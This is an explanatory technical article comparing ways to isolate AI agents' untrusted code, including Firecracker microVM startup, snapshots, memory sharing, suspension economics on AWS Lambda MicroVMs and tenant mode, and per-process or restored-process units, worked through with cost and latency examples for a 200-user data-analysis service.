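In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could start a microVM and reach the application's code in under 125 milliseconds. This required a guest kernel without unnecessary drivers. The standard Ubuntu kernel took about 900 milliseconds longer in the same tests. InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* gives similar figures for commercial services in 2026, of under 200 milliseconds for E2B and under a second for Microsoft's new sandboxes.

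An analyst's script can't run until Python has loaded its packages, which can take much longer than the 125 milliseconds for a microVM. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common data-science packages on a machine that had no copy of its image. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages and 2.1 seconds to start the container and import them. An operator who wants sessions to start quickly therefore gains far more from having the packages ready than from choosing a weaker boundary.

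### Snapshots and ready machines

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment, including its memory, that an operator makes after the software has loaded. A new environment that starts from it skips booting and importing. When Sivaraman and colleagues imported the same three packages one at a time from disk, each took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds. Restoring a snapshot that already contained the package took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

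Larger snapshots take longer to restore. In their tests, the time roughly followed this formula:

restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in MB

A 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds and a 2,000 MB one about 6.5, so a single snapshot with every popular package would slow down scripts that need only two of them. The Readie system picks a small set of snapshots based on 15,299 sample scripts. It starts each request from the snapshot that should be ready soonest and imports any missing packages. The table gives averages for 1,535 other scripts.

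| How the sandbox gets its packages | Average time until ready |
|---|---|
| Installs them for each request | 17.1 s |
| Imports them from one large image | 4.9 s |
| Restores a snapshot made for exactly that set of packages, often from remote storage | 2.3 s |
| Restores one of 33 shared snapshots | 0.8 s |

Snapshots for every set of packages would have taken 279 GB, so most of them didn't fit in the 15 GB the researchers allowed on the host, but the 33 shared snapshots did. On scripts from a different source, Readie's average request time rose to 1.9 seconds, and one request in twenty took more than 7 seconds.

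These snapshots contain packages but no user files. Like Codex's saved setups, they let firm A's employees skip a four-minute installation without sharing an environment, which removes much of the practical reason to isolate by tenant. Saved images can still contain hostile packages, and sessions started from the same image can still generate the same random values.

The operator can't prepare everything in advance. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Later scripts can reuse those packages if the isolation unit is a session, but if it is a job, each new environment has to load them again.

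Operators can hide the remaining delay with a pool of machines that are already running. Agache and colleagues calculate its average size with a standard result from queueing theory:

machines in the pool = starts per second × seconds needed to prepare one

If 200 users start work between 9:00 and 9:10, one arrives every three seconds on average. The operator then needs about six ready machines if each takes 17.4 seconds to prepare, but usually only one if a snapshot cuts this to 0.4 seconds. Real users arrive in bursts, so the operator should keep a few more. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes using the time while the model writes its request to prepare the sandbox the agent will probably need. This hides the start-up delay, but not the time needed to copy large files into the sandbox.

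### Memory for 200 sessions

Suppose the data-analysis service now has four client firms with 50 users each, and all 200 users have a session open. If each session has 512 MiB of memory, the totals are:

guest memory = 200 × 512 MiB = 102,400 MiB = 100 GiB

microVM overhead = 200 × 5 MiB = 1,000 MiB ≈ 1 GiB

The 5 MiB is AWS's upper limit for Firecracker, and Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB. Both figures cover only the Firecracker process on the host. Each session also has its own copy of the guest kernel, Python and the packages, which take up part of the 512 MiB. These copies use much more memory than the Firecracker process does.

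Sharing one environment per firm removes most of these copies, but snapshots can too. Brooker explains that microVMs started from the same snapshot can share any memory that none of them has changed. The next table assumes that each session uses 200 MiB for software that is the same for everyone and 312 MiB for the user's own data.

| Arrangement | Shared software | Users' data | Firecracker | Total |
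|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 session microVMs, nothing shared | 39.1 GiB | 60.9 GiB | 1.0 GiB | 101.0 GiB |
| 200 session microVMs, unchanged memory shared within each firm | 0.8 GiB | 60.9 GiB | 1.0 GiB | 62.7 GiB |
| Four microVMs, one for each firm | 0.8 GiB | 60.9 GiB | 0.02 GiB | 61.7 GiB |

With shared snapshots, separate sessions need only about 1 GiB more memory than one environment per firm. The real difference would be somewhat larger, because a microVM gets its own copy of any shared memory it changes. Agache and colleagues advise against sharing files between microVMs, to limit side channels, so the example shares memory only within a firm. Letting all 200 sessions share one copy would save only another 0.6 GiB.

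The 512 MiB is an assumption, and real needs vary widely. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), a container for general tasks used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 containers fitted into about 100 GB. An analyst with a large spreadsheet could need several gigabytes. *Tide* (2026) points out that agent platforms often run the agent's control program in the microVM along with its scripts, which adds to the memory each session needs.

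### Idle sessions and the five-minute rule

Agent environments spend most of their time waiting for the model or the user. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform and ran their own tests with public agents. In those tests, the processor was idle more than 80% of the time and the memory more than half.

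Operators with their own hosts can lend an idle session's processor time to other sessions, so they mainly pay for its memory. Agache and colleagues say memory makes up about 40% of a server's cost, so an idle environment should cost about 40% as much as a busy one. AWS has run its Lambda machines without problems while promising users up to ten times the capacity the machines had. Promising more capacity than a host has works best when its users are unrelated. If a host runs only firm A's sessions, they may all be busy at the end of the quarter, so the operator needs more spare capacity.

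Customers of Lambda MicroVMs don't get this discount. They pay for a baseline amount of processor and memory for as long as the microVM runs, and extra when it uses more. The default size, with one virtual processor and 2 GB of memory, costs $0.126 an hour at AWS's current prices in Virginia. The processor accounts for 79% of that, even when idle. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* quotes a Reddit user who calculated $3.03 a day, more than nine times the "spot" price of Fargate, AWS's container service. Spot capacity is cheap because AWS can take it back at short notice, so the comparison overstates what an operator pays for isolation.

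Suspending an idle microVM stops the charges for processor and memory. AWS then charges $0.0038 per GB to save its state and $0.00155 per GB to restore it, plus a tiny amount for storage. For a 2 GB microVM, one suspension costs:

2 × ($0.0038 + $0.00155) = $0.0107

Running the same microVM costs $0.000035 a second, so $0.0107 pays for about 305 seconds. Suspending therefore saves money only if the user stays away for more than five minutes. The threshold is the same for larger microVMs, because both prices rise with memory.

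The operator can't know how long a pause will last. But if the microVM suspends after five idle minutes, a pause never costs more than about twice what it would have cost had the operator known its length. AWS's launch example waits 15 minutes, which costs about three cents per long pause before the savings begin.

Suspending much more often is expensive. Park and colleagues applied AWS's prices to recorded agent runs and found that suspending the sandbox after every tool call cut the charge for running time by 65%. But the charges for saving and restoring it raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

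Saving and restoring also take time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.07 seconds to save an E2B sandbox and 0.42 seconds to restore it. A user returning from a break wouldn't notice the delay, but saving and restoring after each of 24 scripts would add about 36 seconds. The paper's own system saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In tests, one step changed about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of its files, so saving took 11 milliseconds and restoring took 2. If cloud companies adopted this method and lowered their prices to match, suspending after every script could become worthwhile.

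### Tenant mode and MicroVMs compared

In Lambda's tenant isolation mode, AWS charges for running time and adds a fee for each new environment, currently $0.000167 per GB. In AWS's example, 1,000 tenants make 10 million requests a month, and 2% need a new environment. The fee comes to $33.40, or 9% of the $368.74 bill.

The extra waiting for new environments may bother users more than the fee. Lambda has to create environments more often because it can't reuse one tenant's idle environment for another. Tenant isolation mode also doesn't support either of Lambda's two ways to shorten the wait: SnapStart, which starts functions from snapshots, and provisioned concurrency, which keeps environments ready.

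Lambda also sets a quota of 2,500 tenant environments for every 1,000 requests that a function may handle at once, and idle environments count toward it. Four firms would probably never reach this limit. But suppose the service had 5,000 users and used each person's name as the tenant identifier. If 3,000 of them ran a script before Lambda removed the idle environments, the service would exceed the quota even if only 50 scripts were running at any moment.

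With MicroVMs, the application controls when environments end, but it also has to manage them. Cui, a consultant on this kind of cloud service, notes that a MicroVM can automatically grow to four times its basic size, but that Lambda doesn't start more MicroVMs when more users arrive. The application has to start them, track which user each one belongs to, and remove them. AgentCore manages environments for the operator but, according to Cui, gives less control over the machine.

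A forgotten microVM of the default size costs about $1 at most, because AWS ends each one after eight hours, including suspended time. If the application removed none of its 200 microVMs on any working day, the bill would reach about $4,000 a month. AWS recommends setting a shorter maximum lifetime and automatically ending microVMs that stay suspended for a long time.

### One working day at current prices

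This example applies these prices to the four firms. Each of the 200 users keeps a session open for eight hours, works with the agent for one hour in total and takes six long breaks. The agent runs 24 scripts of 30 seconds each during the hour of work, so the environment is idle for 80% of that hour. A new environment needs five seconds to load packages and files.

For a session that suspends after five idle minutes, the microVM runs for an hour and a half:

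1.5 × $0.126 + 6 × $0.0107 + $0.005 for launch and storage = $0.258

If every script gets a new 2 GB microVM instead, the operator pays for 35 seconds of running time and for loading the snapshot:

24 × (35 × $0.000035 + 2 × $0.00155) = $0.104

The table gives the cost for all 200 users. The figures are based on the assumptions that a firm's shared microVM uses 16 GB and eight virtual processors all day, and that 5% of requests need a new environment when each firm has one tenant identifier.

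| Unit | Arrangement | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Tenant isolation mode, one identifier per firm | $5 |
| Tenant | One MicroVM per firm, running all day | $32 |
| Session | One MicroVM per session, running all day | $202 |
| Session | One MicroVM per session, suspended after five idle minutes | $52 |
| Job | New MicroVM for each script | $21 |
| Job | Tenant isolation mode, new identifier for each script | $7 |

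Suspension cuts the cost of session environments by about three quarters, to 26 cents per user per day. That compares with 16 cents if all the users in a firm share a microVM. The extra 10 cents limits a hostile script to one user's files on disk instead of 50 users' files. The shared option could cost even less if the application kept idle users' data on disk. Each firm might then need only 4 GB of memory, and the four microVMs would cost about $8 a day.

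Jobs cost less than sessions because the operator deletes each environment right after use and never pays to save it. Almost the entire difference in the table comes from idle time, since the price of computing hardly differs. One GB for one second costs $0.0000175 in a MicroVM, including the processor, and $0.0000167 in an ordinary Lambda function on an x86 processor.

The option in the last row has drawbacks despite its apparent low cost. The service would create 600 environments an hour, and Lambda controls how long each one is kept. If that were two hours, the service would have about 1,200 environments at a time, nearly half the quota for 1,000 simultaneous requests. As with any job unit, the agent would also have to reload its data for every script, which in this example adds two minutes of waiting to each user's day.

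AWS's examples describe heavier work. A programmer's environment costs $12.41 a month if it runs for two and a half hours a day and spends a quarter of that time at four times its basic size. A ten-minute job that tests or scans code in an 8 GB microVM costs $0.112.

### Units smaller than a session

Starting a new process for every call is quick. *EffGen* (2026) ran a one-line Python program in a new, isolated interpreter 20 times and measured a median of 28 milliseconds. The program loaded no packages, so a real analysis would take longer. For agents that execute a lot of code, the paper suggests keeping one interpreter running, which is faster but lets one call leave data behind for the next. All the interpreters also share a kernel.

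A language-level isolate separates code within one process, usually inside a JavaScript engine. Agache and colleagues rejected this kind of separation for Lambda. According to InfoQ, Cloudflare uses isolates for lighter work and containers for full sandboxes. An agent could use an isolate to add up a column of numbers, but not to run ordinary Linux programs. Isolates are also a weaker boundary than microVMs for hostile code, because they depend on the language engine having no serious flaws.

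Another option is to keep the process and undo whatever the last request did to it. Alzayat, Mace and colleagues (2022), in *Groundhog*, did this in five steps:

1. Start the program and run it once with dummy input, so that it loads everything it needs.
2. Save a copy of its memory.
3. Run one real request while Linux records which parts of the memory change.
4. Return the answer and restore the changed parts from the copy.
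5. Accept the next request only when the memory is clean.

Restoring took a median of 3.7 milliseconds in tests with 58 functions, and it happened after the user had the response. The typical response took 1.5% longer. On a fully loaded server, the number of requests per second fell by 2.5% at the median, but by about half for the worst-affected functions.

Groundhog relies on each request being independent of the last, which is rarely true of an agent's scripts. If the first script cleans a dataset and keeps it in memory, the second can't use it. Programs also can't freely open files or network connections, so an agent couldn't download packages as it does now. Groundhog restores memory but not storage, so a salary list saved on disk would still be there for the next request. As an optimisation, it can skip restoring memory when two successive users trust each other, but their requests then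 in effect share an isolation unit.

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try several solutions and return to an earlier state when one fails. It runs inside a Firecracker microVM and restores files as well as memory. An operator could use the same method to reset an environment between jobs, but would first have to make sure hostile code couldn't tamper with the software that performs the reset.

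| Unit | What the next step loses | What code it can run |
|---|---|---|
| New process for each call | Variables and loaded packages | Most Linux programs |
| Language isolate for each call | Everything the application doesn't pass on | Only code made for that language engine |
| Process restored between requests | Anything the last request kept in memory | Programs that don't need their own files or connections |
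| New microVM for one step | Everything the application doesn't copy out | Most Linux programs |

If the code may be hostile, a new microVM for one step is the most compatible of these options. *Tracekit Box* also uses a Firecracker feature that lets the host give each microVM only the communication channels it needs. For example, a job that reads a supplier's spreadsheet could have a single channel for returning its results.

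The operator doesn't have to use a separate microVM for every script. If the payroll employee's session used them only for scripts that open suppliers' files, and 2 of the day's 24 scripts did, the extra microVMs would add less than one cent to the session's 26-cent cost and about ten seconds of waiting.
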